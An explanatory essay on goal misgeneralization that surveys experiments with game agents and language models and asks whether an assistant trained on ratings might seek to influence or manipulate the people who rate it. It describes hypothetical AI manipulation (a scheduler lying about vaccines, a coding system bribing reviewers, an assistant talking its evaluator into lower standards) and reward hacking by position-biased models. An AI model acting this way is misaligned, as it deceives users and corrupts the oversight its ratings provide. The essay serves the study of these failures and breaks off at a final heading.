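# What documented cases of goal misgeneralization predict about AI attitudes toward influencing users

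## Learned goals, proxy goals and the people who judge the output

Goal misgeneralization happens when a machine-learning system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend, even though its feedback during training was correct. In the standard example, a video-game agent earned its reward by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of each level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent mostly ran to the right-hand end anyway.

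The term "goal misgeneralization" came into use around 2022, and the idea has since reached readers well outside machine learning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey for policymakers that drew on more than 100 experts, presents it as one way a model can become misaligned, meaning that it tends to behave in ways that conflict with what its developers or users intend. The report still uses the coin agent as its example. Its glossary describes a system that learns "a goal consistent with its training data but generalises incorrectly to new data", but omits the failure's distinctive feature, which is that the system is still good at what it does.

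The same thing could happen to conversational assistants, because they learn from judgments of their answers. Their designers want them to be helpful and accurate. A policy that aimed only at high ratings, by whatever means, might get nearly the same reward as a helpful and accurate one, at least as long as it couldn't change the people or models rating it. After release, it may be able to change them. Can we predict anything about what it would do then from the documented cases, most of which come from simple games?

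### How a policy learns from rewards and ratings

A policy is the rule a trained system follows to turn what it observes into what it does. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a thermostat that observes the room temperature and switches a heater on or off. It gets a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first it switches the heater at random. Over many rounds, the training algorithm makes the actions that brought reward more likely, until the thermostat has a sensible policy, such as "on below 70, off otherwise".

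The reward is not part of that finished rule. It only selected the rule, and it would just as readily have selected another that kept the room at 70 during training for a different reason. In deployment, the policy keeps running whether or not anyone still computes a reward.

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so developers learn one from people's preferences. Lambert describes the basic recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in three steps. Developers first teach a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally they adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, this took roughly 10,000 instruction examples, 33,000 prompts for the reward model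 and 31,000 for the final step. That step looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_\theta(x,y)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right).$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the policy's answer and $r_\theta$ the reward model's score. The second term penalizes drift from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model before this step, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

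The evaluator is the person or model whose judgment the reward is based on. Often it is a paid annotator, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out how much power this gives annotators over a model's behaviour. It can also be another model working from written principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. In a template from *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a model receives the full constitution of Anthropic's assistant Claude, a prompt and several candidate answers. It explains in two or three sentences which answer fits the constitution best, then gives that answer's number. In these setups, the evaluator need not be the user who later talks to the finished assistant.

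In a video game, each action changes what the agent faces next. Standard RLHF also differs from a game in this respect because, as Lambert explains, one prompt and one answer make up a complete episode, and the next prompt comes from a dataset regardless of what the model just wrote. This setup is called a contextual bandit, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment that shares its title with Lambert's book, notes that many methods make this simplification. An answer can still flatter or mislead the evaluator about that answer. But if the evaluator really stays fixed, the answer cannot earn reward by changing the beliefs, standards or preferences that the evaluator will bring to later answers. Below, "shaping the evaluator" means making such changes, and "fixed-evaluator training" means training that rules them out.

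### Low reward, but a goal all the same

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of the phenomenon. A policy trained on a reward $R$ misgeneralizes its goal if, in a changed environment, it earns little of $R$ but still acts capably, as though it were optimizing some other reward $R'$.

Low reward is easy to measure. It is harder to establish that a system behaves "as though it were optimizing" a goal, and the method used for this comes from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). It is a test of whether a goal or a plain input-output rule more easily explains the system's behaviour. A falling stone is a device in this sense, because Newton's laws explain its parabolic path and a desire to reach the ground does not. A Go-playing network is easier to explain by a goal, because "it wants to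 win at Go" is short and predicts a good deal, while a description of the mechanism is an enormous list of numbers. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when cold" and "keep the room near the target" are about equally simple.

To turn this into a calculation, take an observed path $\tau$ through the environment. The agent mixture, $p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau)$, is the average probability of that path over a list of candidate goals, with each goal weighted by how plausible it was beforehand. The device mixture, $p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)$, is the same kind of average over rules that have no goal. If both kinds of explanation start out equally likely, then

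$$P(\text{agent}\mid\tau)=\frac{p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau)+p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)}.$$

Formally, a policy shows goal misgeneralization when its test reward is low and $p_{\mathrm{agt}}$ exceeds $p_{\mathrm{dev}}$ on average over the paths it takes.

Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on a 20-by-20 grid, where they generated four types of path. The candidate goals were the squares an agent could reach, and the devices were rules that depend only on the type of square just ahead. In the table, a smaller $-\log p$ means a better explanation.

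| Type of path | What the policy does | $-\log p_{\mathrm{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\mathrm{dev}}$ | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In distribution | Takes the shortest path to the usual goal square | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | The goal has moved; takes the shortest path to the old square | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | Starts somewhere unfamiliar; moves at random for 50 steps unless it hits the one route it knows | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
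| Robust | The goal has moved; takes the shortest path to the new square | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method distinguishes a misgeneralizing policy, which heads for the wrong place, from one that moves aimlessly. But it gives the misgeneralizing and robust policies the same score, 0.9999, and only the reward distinguishes them. This is a fairly easy test, because the paths came from a procedure that imitates each kind of behaviour rather than from trained networks.

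Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to choose sensible prior weights for the goals and that the computation soon becomes intractable in large environments. Applying the idea to an assistant raises another problem, because the calculation can only find goals that somebody put on the list. The list is obvious on a grid, but for a language model it would have to include "get high ratings" from the start, along with every rival explanation of the same answers.

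### A definition that needs no goal inside the system

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) offers a broader definition that covers any learning system, including those not trained with reinforcement learning. In this definition, a policy is capable of a task in some setting if a little tuning or a suitable prompt would get it to do the task well there. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if one can view that behaviour as performing the task well without any tuning. A policy misgeneralizes its goal when, in a new setting, it is capable of what the intended goal requires, but its behaviour is inconsistent with that goal and consistent with another.

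Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the policy was able to do the right thing. Suppose the coin in CoinRun turned invisible and the agent ran purposefully to the right. This would count as goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' definition, since reward is low and the behaviour looks goal-directed. Shah and colleagues would call it a failure of capability, because the agent can't steer toward a coin it can't detect.

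Their definition also does not require the policy to represent a goal internally or have any desire to reach one. One can therefore ask whether an assistant behaves consistently with a proxy goal, such as getting high ratings, without first settling what, if anything, it wants. This makes the definition somewhat loose, since several goals can fit the same behaviour in a given setting. Shah and colleagues also call their account of capability provisional.

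### Two failures that look similar

A policy can do badly in a new situation because its skills stop working there. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a simulated 3D world. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This loss of capability tends to be a milder problem than a wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues argue that an incompetent agent can only cause accidents, while a competent one with the wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states.

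Specification gaming is a different failure, in which the policy scores well on a reward that was itself wrong or incomplete. Bengio and colleagues, who call this "goal misspecification", cite an experiment in which AI systems received feedback that rewarded convincing answers. The systems became more persuasive to the people checking their answers, but were not correct more often.

Langosco and colleagues suggest distinguishing specification gaming from goal misgeneralization by checking how well a policy scores on the reward it was trained on. A policy that games its specification scores well, whereas the coin agent scores badly because it runs past the coin it is still rewarded for reaching.

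This works well for coins but is harder to apply when the reward is somebody's opinion. An assistant might persuade its evaluator to lower their standards and then receive excellent ratings. Judged by those ratings, the case looks like specification gaming, but the answers are poor by the standards the evaluator held during training, which makes it look like goal misgeneralization. The earlier standards seem the better basis for judgment, because goal misgeneralization by definition involves correct feedback *during training*, and a policy should not be able to change the diagnosis by changing the judge.

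### What a policy does when it can change the user

An attitude toward influence is how a policy behaves when it can change a user's preferences or beliefs. It may seek to change them, avoid changing them, or be indifferent. Suppose an assistant coaches someone for a 10-kilometre race and the runner rates it every week. An assistant that seeks influence might persuade the runner early on that finishing is good enough, because a modest target is easier to meet. One that avoids influence would leave the target alone even if lowering it would improve the ratings. An indifferent one would give the same advice whether or not the advice changed the target.

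An assistant that is indifferent to influencing users may still change their preferences. According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), most systems that work with people will affect their preferences, intentionally or not. A change in a user's preferences is therefore weak evidence that the assistant was trying to cause it.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four aspects of manipulation: whether the system has an incentive to influence people, whether it has intent, how covert the influence is, and whether it does harm. Under the paper's definitions, a system has an incentive if influencing people raises the reward it receives in training. It has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the influence serves some objective, which the paper explicitly says implies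 nothing about the system's moral status. One possible test for intent is whether the system would adapt its behaviour if its actions had different effects. For the running coach, one could change the setup so that lowering the runner's target no longer improved the ratings, and see whether the persuasion stopped.

By the definition in Carroll et al., training with a fixed evaluator creates no incentive to shape the evaluator, since doing so never earned reward. But a system's behaviour may not match its incentives. Carroll and colleagues stress that a system may fail to act on an incentive it has, and that language models can pick up manipulative behaviour by imitating human text, with no reward for it. Goal misgeneralization would be another route to such behaviour, in which training rewards a proxy goal for ordinary reasons and influence later turns out to serve that goal.

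Shah and colleagues give two invented examples of how a misgeneralized goal could lead an AI to influence users. In the first, a scheduling assistant has learned to book Alice's meetings in restaurants rather than wherever she prefers. When Alice asks for a video call during a pandemic, it talks her into the restaurant with a falsehood about vaccines. In the second, which they describe as quite implausible in its details, a programming system has learned to get people to click "merge" on its code, and it eventually resorts to bribery. The programming system has something close to an approval goal, which is the proxy goal of getting high ratings by whatever means. The scheduler has no interest in approval, but it still manipulates Alice's beliefs.

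*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal reason to also take the possibility seriously. It considers a model that learns to label code as correct or incorrect from an engineer's verdicts. Even if every verdict in training is right, the model could fit the data equally well by reporting whether the code is correct or by reporting what the engineer would conclude. These policies give different answers when the code has bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method does not favor any one of the policies that perform optimally in training, and the evaluator makes mistakes on some cases outside training, the method may produce the policy that simulates the evaluator.

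The word "may" matters here because the theorem establishes only that the outcome is possible, not how often it happens. The theorem also concerns a policy that *predicts* the evaluator's verdict, which is much less than trying to change the evaluator. A policy could learn to say what the engineer would approve without ever doing anything to make the engineer easier to please.

A distinguishing situation is one in which the intended goal and a proxy goal call for different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) models the risky case as a shift from training in which such situations are very rare to deployment in which they are common. A chance to shape the evaluator is a distinguishing situation for the approval goal. Training with a fixed evaluator includes no such chances, so the ratings cannot have directly taught the policy what to do when one arises.

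When an assistant first has a chance to influence the person who judges its output, what it does depends on how it generalizes from everything else it learned. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether an agent's behavior in new environments can be predicted from how developers trained it, using more than 100 training pipelines and over 250 new environments for each. Nobody has a comparable set of trials for assistants in this situation, so most of the evidence has to come from agents that faced a different choice for the first time.

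## Agents that learned a place, a colour or an answer position

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, the game in the best-known case, to test how well agents trained on some levels could play levels they had never seen. It was not designed to trick them. CoinRun is a simple platform game in which the character starts at the far left and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are obstacles, some of them moving, that kill the character on contact. The coin is the only source of reward, and a level ends when the character dies, gets the coin or runs out of its 1,000 time steps.

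CoinRun's computer-generated levels vary widely in layout and difficulty, so an agent has to learn to jump and dodge rather than memorize moves. But the coin is always at the far right during training. CoinRun meets both conditions that Langosco and colleagues say goal misgeneralization requires: training varied enough to produce robust skills, and a proxy that matches the intended goal in training but separates from it later.

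### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained their agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, with a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. The agent saw only pixels. In every training level the coin was next to the end wall, but in the test levels it was at a random spot that the character could reach. The agent still mostly ran to the end, getting past the enemies and obstacles on the way.

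The coin often lies on the way to the end of the level, so an agent that ignores it will still often collect it. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested this with a crude policy that switches at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right. It got the coin in 55.50% of levels. A trained agent, tested on 50,000 levels, got it in 59.13%, and they think the difference may come entirely from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level they show, the agent jumps against the right-hand wall forever while the coin is visible behind it.

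Langosco and colleagues did a similar check by working out how often a policy that couldn't see the coin would hit it by accident. Their agent missed the coin slightly less often than such a policy would, even when every training coin had been at the end of the level, so it may have learned a little about coins. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network that had a memory, and found no sign of this. When they made the coin invisible, the agent's reward hardly changed. Their results are averages over ten training runs, each tested on 1,000 episodes.

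Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the agent's failure is goal misgeneralization only if it was able to collect the coin, and is otherwise a failure of capability. Armstrong and colleagues, several of whom work for the company Aligned AI, provide some evidence that it was able to. The company's algorithm used unrewarded footage from 50 of the new levels to produce two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin, and a person chose the second. After 100,000 more time steps of training on that reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, and it turned back for the coin in the level where the standard agent had got stuck. The company is reporting on its own product, and the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. But the original training took 200 million steps, and the small amount of extra training suggests that the agent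 already had most of the skill.

### How many exceptions it takes

Langosco and colleagues next trained a series of agents, varying the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin. They measured two kinds of failure: how often the agent died or got stuck on ordinary levels, and how often it reached the end without the coin on levels with a random coin. With random coins in just 2% of training levels (about 2,000 out of 100,000), the agent went for the coin far more reliably. Higher shares improved this further.

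Shah and colleagues instead varied how far the coin was from the end of the level. They let it lie anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level during training, and the resulting agent collected coins anywhere in the level at test. Their code placed coins in steps of a tenth of the level's length, so about two in three training levels had a coin short of the end, though never far short of it. In the 2% experiment, which also worked, the coin was rarely moved from the end, but when it was, it could be anywhere. It is encouraging that Shah and colleagues' agent went for coins in the left half of a level at test, though it had never seen one there in training.

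The 2% figure isn't a general threshold. Langosco and colleagues didn't try smaller shares, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* reports figures that differ about tenfold between two similar tasks in which a mouse looks for cheese in a simple maze. In one, the cheese was usually in the top left corner, and standard training kept producing mice that headed for the corner until about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese somewhere else. In the other, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and separating the two in about 1% of mazes was enough to stop the mice from heading for the dish instead.

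The same paper shows that developers can make rare exceptions more effective by adding an adversary, a procedure that keeps choosing the training mazes in which the policy falls furthest short of the best possible score. A mouse that runs to the corner does badly when the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary picks those mazes more and more often. With the adversary, 1% of exceptions was enough to prevent the failure in the corner maze too. But an adversary that can only replay mazes from the training supply cannot help if the supply contains no exceptions. A version that edits mazes prevented the failure even when training started with no exceptions, provided that its edits could move the cheese away from the corner.

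### One agent, two proxies

Learning to run to the right was only half of what happened in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues used an actor-critic method, which trains two components together. The critic estimates from the screen how much reward is still to come. The actor alone chooses the character's moves, so it is the policy. Training makes a move more likely if it turned out better than the critic had estimated.

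Langosco and colleagues tested what the critic had learned by giving it 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Maps of which pixels most affected the estimate highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin. So the critic had learned that reward is near when the end wall is near, which had been true in every training level.

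If the actor had also learned to seek the wall, it should stop there. This is impossible to tell in an ordinary level, because a solid wall stops both an agent heading for the wall and one simply heading right. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time it went straight through and kept going right. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall and then dropped as the agent ran on.

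The actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the wall, so anyone who had inspected only the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour. Langosco and colleagues call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy" and point out that an actor could misgeneralize even if its critic had learned the true value of everything.

The experiment also shows that in ordinary levels the agent ended up at the coin's original location only because a wall was in the way. This corrects a common summary of the case, found in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, that the agent navigated to that location. The result is relevant to the question of influence because the agent had never had the option of going through the wall in training.

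### Cheese in the corner

Langosco and colleagues' first maze experiment is closer to what that summary describes. The agent is a mouse that gets its reward by reaching a piece of cheese. In the original game the cheese can be anywhere in the maze, but Langosco and colleagues put it in the top right corner of every training maze. When they then moved it to random places, the mouse ran to the corner. Each maze was new, so the mouse had to find its way there every time.

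Langosco and colleagues also made the corner a less reliable guide by placing the cheese anywhere within a square region at the top right, with sides ranging from 1 to 16 squares. The mouse did better on fully random mazes as the region grew, but it kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large, which they found somewhat surprising. This contrasts oddly with CoinRun, where Shah and colleagues found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough to stop the agent relying on a proxy.

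Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied these mice more closely in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, especially one whose training cheese had always been in a 5-by-5 corner of a 25-by-25 grid. From 10,000 random mazes, they kept the 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside that corner and the routes to the cheese and to the corner split, so that the mouse had to choose. It still reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Mice trained with cheese in a region only one or two squares wide never pursued cheese outside the 5-by-5 corner.

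The mouse's behaviour was also fairly predictable. Mini and colleagues correctly predicted whether it would go for the cheese in 82.4% of the mazes using just three distances: the straight-line distance from the corner to the cheese, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, and the number of steps from the fork to the cheese. The mouse went for closer cheese more often. Only the number of steps should matter to an efficient mouse, since it can't walk through walls, but the straight-line distance from the fork made a difference even after Mini and colleagues accounted for steps. They conclude that seeing cheese nearby prompts the mouse to pursue it.

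Mini and colleagues then looked inside the network and found that 11 of the 128 channels in a layer about halfway through tracked the position of the cheese. Each channel is a small grid of numbers laid out like the maze. Changing a single number in one channel, out of 32,768 in the layer, often sent the mouse to a different part of the maze while it ignored the real cheese. In another test, they replaced the activity in all 11 channels with activity from a different maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese in that maze was somewhere else, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

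So a mouse that runs past the cheese may still have detected it. Its network can contain the information needed for the intended goal while its behaviour follows something else. The network also doesn't contain a neat pair of goals. In a blog version of *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the researchers withdrew their earlier description of the mouse's goals as a combination of the cheese and the top right region. They had expected to find those two goals and had dismissed mazes that didn't fit as exceptions.

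### A yellow line or a yellow gem

In the CoinRun and cheese experiments, the agent could have learned to seek either a position or an object. Langosco and colleagues' other maze experiment removed position as a cue by putting the training reward, a yellow diagonal line, in random places. At test, each maze contained a red line and a yellow gem. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time (n=102), excluding mazes where the path to the gem went through the red line.

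This is a failure only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things, and its training rewards don't favour either goal. Langosco and colleagues make the same qualification.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents to test whether the agent had learned colour rather than shape, as the original result suggested. They found a more complicated picture, partly because the original comparison was uneven. The agent receives an image shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, and the shrinking made lines disappear about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. The line and the gem were also slightly different yellows.

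Ramanauskas and Şimşek rebuilt the game with pure colours and small mazes without dead ends, so that neither object could block the way to the other. This cut a training run from about 40 hours of computing to 40 minutes, which let them train 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets a network's starting weights and the levels it trains on. Most of these agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line. Several had no preference, though they navigated the maze just as well. When the line was green instead of red, many agents chose the line.

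A computer stores an image as red, green and blue channels, and pure yellow is full red plus full green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both. Against a black background, the green channel shows a yellow gem but not a red line. An agent that relies on green will therefore go for the gem, and to a human observer it will look as though it cares about colour.

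To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek gave the agents a choice between a red line and a green line on a black background. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between red and green explained just over half of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line ($R^2 = 0.56$), so the colour channel matters a lot but can't fully explain that preference.

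They also trained 512 agents to find a white line, again changing only the seed. Only one of them was highly capable and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Someone who trained a handful of agents would almost certainly have missed that behaviour. A test of one trained agent may therefore not hold for the next, even if the developers change nothing but the seed.

### Language models that learned to answer "A"

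Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) ran a rough equivalent of the CoinRun experiment on language models in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions with four options, and had another model write wrong options that resembled common mistakes. They trained some models on 1,266 of these questions with the correct answer always at option A, and others on the same questions with the options shuffled. Every rewarded answer was correct, so the failure is goal misgeneralization rather than specification gaming, despite the paper's title.

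The test used 135 new questions with the options in random order, so guessing would get 25% right. Meta's Llama 3.1-8B got 82% right after shuffled training and 31% after always-A training. It picked A on 26% of questions after shuffled training and 94% after always-A training. Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B got about 67% right after shuffled training and 26% after always-A training, when it picked A 99% of the time.

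The larger Qwen2.5 models had the same reward but kept their high accuracy and seldom chose A by default. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since an 8-billion-parameter Llama collapsed.

Many models that picked A could still do the mathematics. One problem asked how much more juice box C costs than box B, given that box A costs 4 dollars, B costs 5 dollars more than A, and C costs 7 dollars more than A. Qwen2.5-3B worked out that B costs 9 dollars and C costs 11, and got the correct difference of 2, which was option D, but it answered A. Mishra and colleagues used two methods to measure how often this happened. A simple program checked whether the last number in the reasoning was the correct answer even though the model had picked the wrong option. A second language model judged whether the reasoning supported the correct solution. The table gives both results, with the program's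 figure first. "Retrained" means that a model got 200 further training steps on shuffled questions after its always-A training.

| Model | Shuffled training | Always-A training | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2% / 11.4% | 28.6% / 42.7% | 17.8% / 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0% / 5.7% | 19.3% / 65.9% | 0% / 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2% / 4.0% | 4.4% / 10.1% | 0% / 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.2% / 2.5% | 1.7% / 5.4% | 0% / 0.5% |
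| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.5% / 2.2% | 15.6% / 29.1% | 1.2% / 11.1% |

The two measures are far apart for Qwen2.5-3B, at 19% and 66%, so the exact rate is uncertain, but both rose steeply in the models that had learned to answer A. The order of training may be one reason. The models gave only a letter in the first of three stages and didn't reason before answering until the last, so the habit of choosing A could have formed before they produced any reasoning that conflicted with it. The reward also never depended on whether the reasoning and the answer agreed.

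"Choose A" probably doesn't count as a goal under Langosco and colleagues' definition, because a rule that always outputs the same letter is about as simple as a device can be. Shah and colleagues' definition fits better, because the models whose reasoning reached the right number were clearly capable of the intended task, but their answers were consistent with a different one.

The habit also spread to questions unrelated to the training. Mishra and colleagues tried 50 questions on biology, chemistry, computer science, logic and management. Qwen2.5-1.5B picked A on 72–80% of them after always-A training, depending on the seed, and on 24–32% after shuffled training. The researchers then asked models to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. The always-A version of Qwen2.5-1.5B chose killing in 84% of 50 samples when it was option A and never when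 it was option B, so it was following the letter rather than expressing a preference for killing. Most of the larger models hardly ever chose killing in either position, and the test used a single prompt, so it mainly shows how far the habit can extend in a susceptible model.

After retraining on shuffled questions, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B mostly stopped contradicting their own reasoning, as the table shows, but Qwen2.5-1.5B improved much less. The habit of picking A persisted more outside mathematics. Two of the three retrained versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B still picked A on about 84% of the questions from other subjects, which is no better than before the retraining, and the model still chose killing 70% of the time when it was option A. With only 50 questions, differences of a few points mean little. But a developer who checked only the mathematics scores could easily have concluded that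 some of these models were fixed. Mishra and colleagues didn't test including a few shuffled questions from the start of training, so it is unknown whether 2% would have been enough here too.

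## Agents that learned a means, a companion or a habit

The corner of the maze and option A were only places where the reward happened to be. Influence over people is different, because winning someone's trust or agreement can help an AI get a good rating. In several documented cases that are closer to this, the proxy involved a useful tool, another player or a routine with a user, or the agent changed its environment until the proxy stopped working.

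### Keys that open nothing

Langosco and colleagues built Keys and Chests, a maze containing keys and locked chests, from a 2019 suggestion by Matthew Barnett. The agent picks up a key by walking over it, and opening a chest uses up one key. The agent is rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so finding keys was harder than finding chests to open with them. This training was consistent with a range of goals, from "open chests, and fetch keys when you need them" to "collect every key, and open chests along the way".

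For the test, Langosco and colleagues put in twice as many keys as chests. The agent took detours to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Often this only delayed the reward. But occasionally the agent left chests unopened and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues think the agent may have learned to pursue keys more easily than chests because keys offer more frequent signs of progress.

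*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* describes a rebuilt version of the keys-and-chests task, with three keys and ten chests in ordinary mazes and ten keys and three chests in the exceptions. An agent can open at most three chests in either kind of maze, so a smaller available reward can't explain a lower score in the exceptions. Standard training produced agents that collected too many keys unless at least about 10% of the training mazes were exceptions.

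This was also the game in which the paper's adversary, which picks out mazes where the policy falls furthest short of the best possible score, performed poorly. The adversary has to estimate that score, and one version used the best score the agent had ever achieved in the maze. Where chests are scarce, an agent seldom gets a high score by luck, so the adversary underestimated how much the agent was missing. With this estimate, the version that also edits mazes did worse than standard training. The same adversary worked well in this game only when a program calculated the true best score. It then did well at every share of exceptions tried, down to one maze in 100,000.

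Keys are a better analogue than coins in one respect, because they do produce the reward. An assistant might similarly come to pursue a user's trust for its own sake, because people who trust it are more likely to take its good advice. The analogy is weaker for shaping the evaluator, because the agent used keys throughout training, whereas changing the evaluator's standards never helped earn reward in fixed-evaluator training.

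A language model can pick up a useless key without any such training. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B navigate small text mazes. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door but left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Few of its moves were wasteful, but 75% of those were towards the key.

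Arghal and colleagues also built mazes with two equally short routes and put a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in identical mazes without a key, though that difference could easily be chance. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instructions in the prompt didn't fully suppress this association. If so, the attraction to keys has the same kind of origin as the imitated manipulation that Carroll and colleagues warn about.

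### Shields after the monsters have gone

In Monster Gridworld, a game by Shah and colleagues, the test differs from training only in that the agent plays for longer. The agent starts on a 14-by-14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters that chase it. It gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point when it collides with a monster without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. The best strategy is to concentrate on shields while monsters remain and on apples afterwards.

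Some agents trained on episodes of only 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present. Their training was consistent with a preference for shields only when monsters are around, a preference for shields at all times, or anything in between. Shah and colleagues then let them play for 200 steps. The agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so they collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. They still collected some apples, so the goal they had learned was somewhere between the two preferences.

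This happened even though the agents had scored for eating apples in training and never directly for picking up shields. But an agent that has hardly ever seen the grid without monsters has had little chance to learn that shields are useless then. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did have that chance, and they behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes. Once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

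The results are fairly solid for a toy example. Shah and colleagues trained ten agents for each episode length, dropped the best and the worst, and tested the other eight on 100 episodes each.

This is a useful analogue because a longer run was enough to produce the new situation. Developers might train an assistant on short conversations and then release it to people who talk to it for months, which gives it time to change what they want. The comparison also suggests a remedy, since longer training episodes fixed the problem, but they did so because their later steps included the new situation. Longer conversations with an evaluator whose preferences never change would not fix it.

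### Felling the last tree

The agent in Tree Gridworld, also by Shah and colleagues, never stops learning, so there is no separate test. It lives on a 10-by-10 grid that starts with ten trees, and it scores 1 point for each tree it chops down. New trees grow more readily when more are standing. With $n$ trees left, the chance that a new one appears is

$$r=\max\left(r_{\min},\ r_{\max}\,\frac{\log(1+n)}{\log(1+n_{\max})}\right),$$

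where $n_{\max}=10$, $r_{\max}=0.3$ and $r_{\min}=10^{-6}$. This works out at about 29% with nine trees standing, 9% with one, and one in a million with none. An agent that wants a lot of wood in the long run should therefore leave most of the trees alone and take only what grows back.

At first the agent moved at random and rarely hit a tree, so there were usually ten standing. While it was this clumsy, chopping faster always increased its reward. Its experience so far fit the goal of chopping sustainably, the goal of chopping as fast as possible, and many goals in between. Once it became good at chopping, it went for trees even when only one to three were left, and it felled every tree on most of the 256 copies of the grid it was playing at once. Its reward fell to almost nothing and stayed there for a long time.

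The agent created the new situation by getting better at chopping trees. It could hardly have encountered a sparse forest while it was still bad at chopping, and by the time it did, it had already learned to chop whatever trees were there.

Eventually the agent learned to leave the last few trees alone, and the forest recovered. By the end it hardly chopped when there were six trees or fewer and chopped readily when there were seven or more, so there were usually between six and nine. Shah and colleagues show one run picked at random and report the same pattern in others. They also set $r_{\min}$ to zero, so that trees could not regrow on an empty grid. The agent still felled every tree and never recovered, because it had no trees left to practise on.

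Shah and colleagues count this case as goal misgeneralization because the agent was able to chop at different speeds and its behaviour at that point fitted the goal of chopping as fast as possible, which is all their definition requires. But the agent may not have had a wrong goal. It may just not have learned yet what happens when the trees run out. In a system that is still learning, a wrong goal and a missing piece of knowledge can look the same from outside.

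The agent learned restraint because felling the forest destroyed its own reward. But an assistant that persuaded its evaluator to accept worse answers would get better ratings, and if it were still learning from those ratings, they would reinforce the persuasion.

### "What's 6?"

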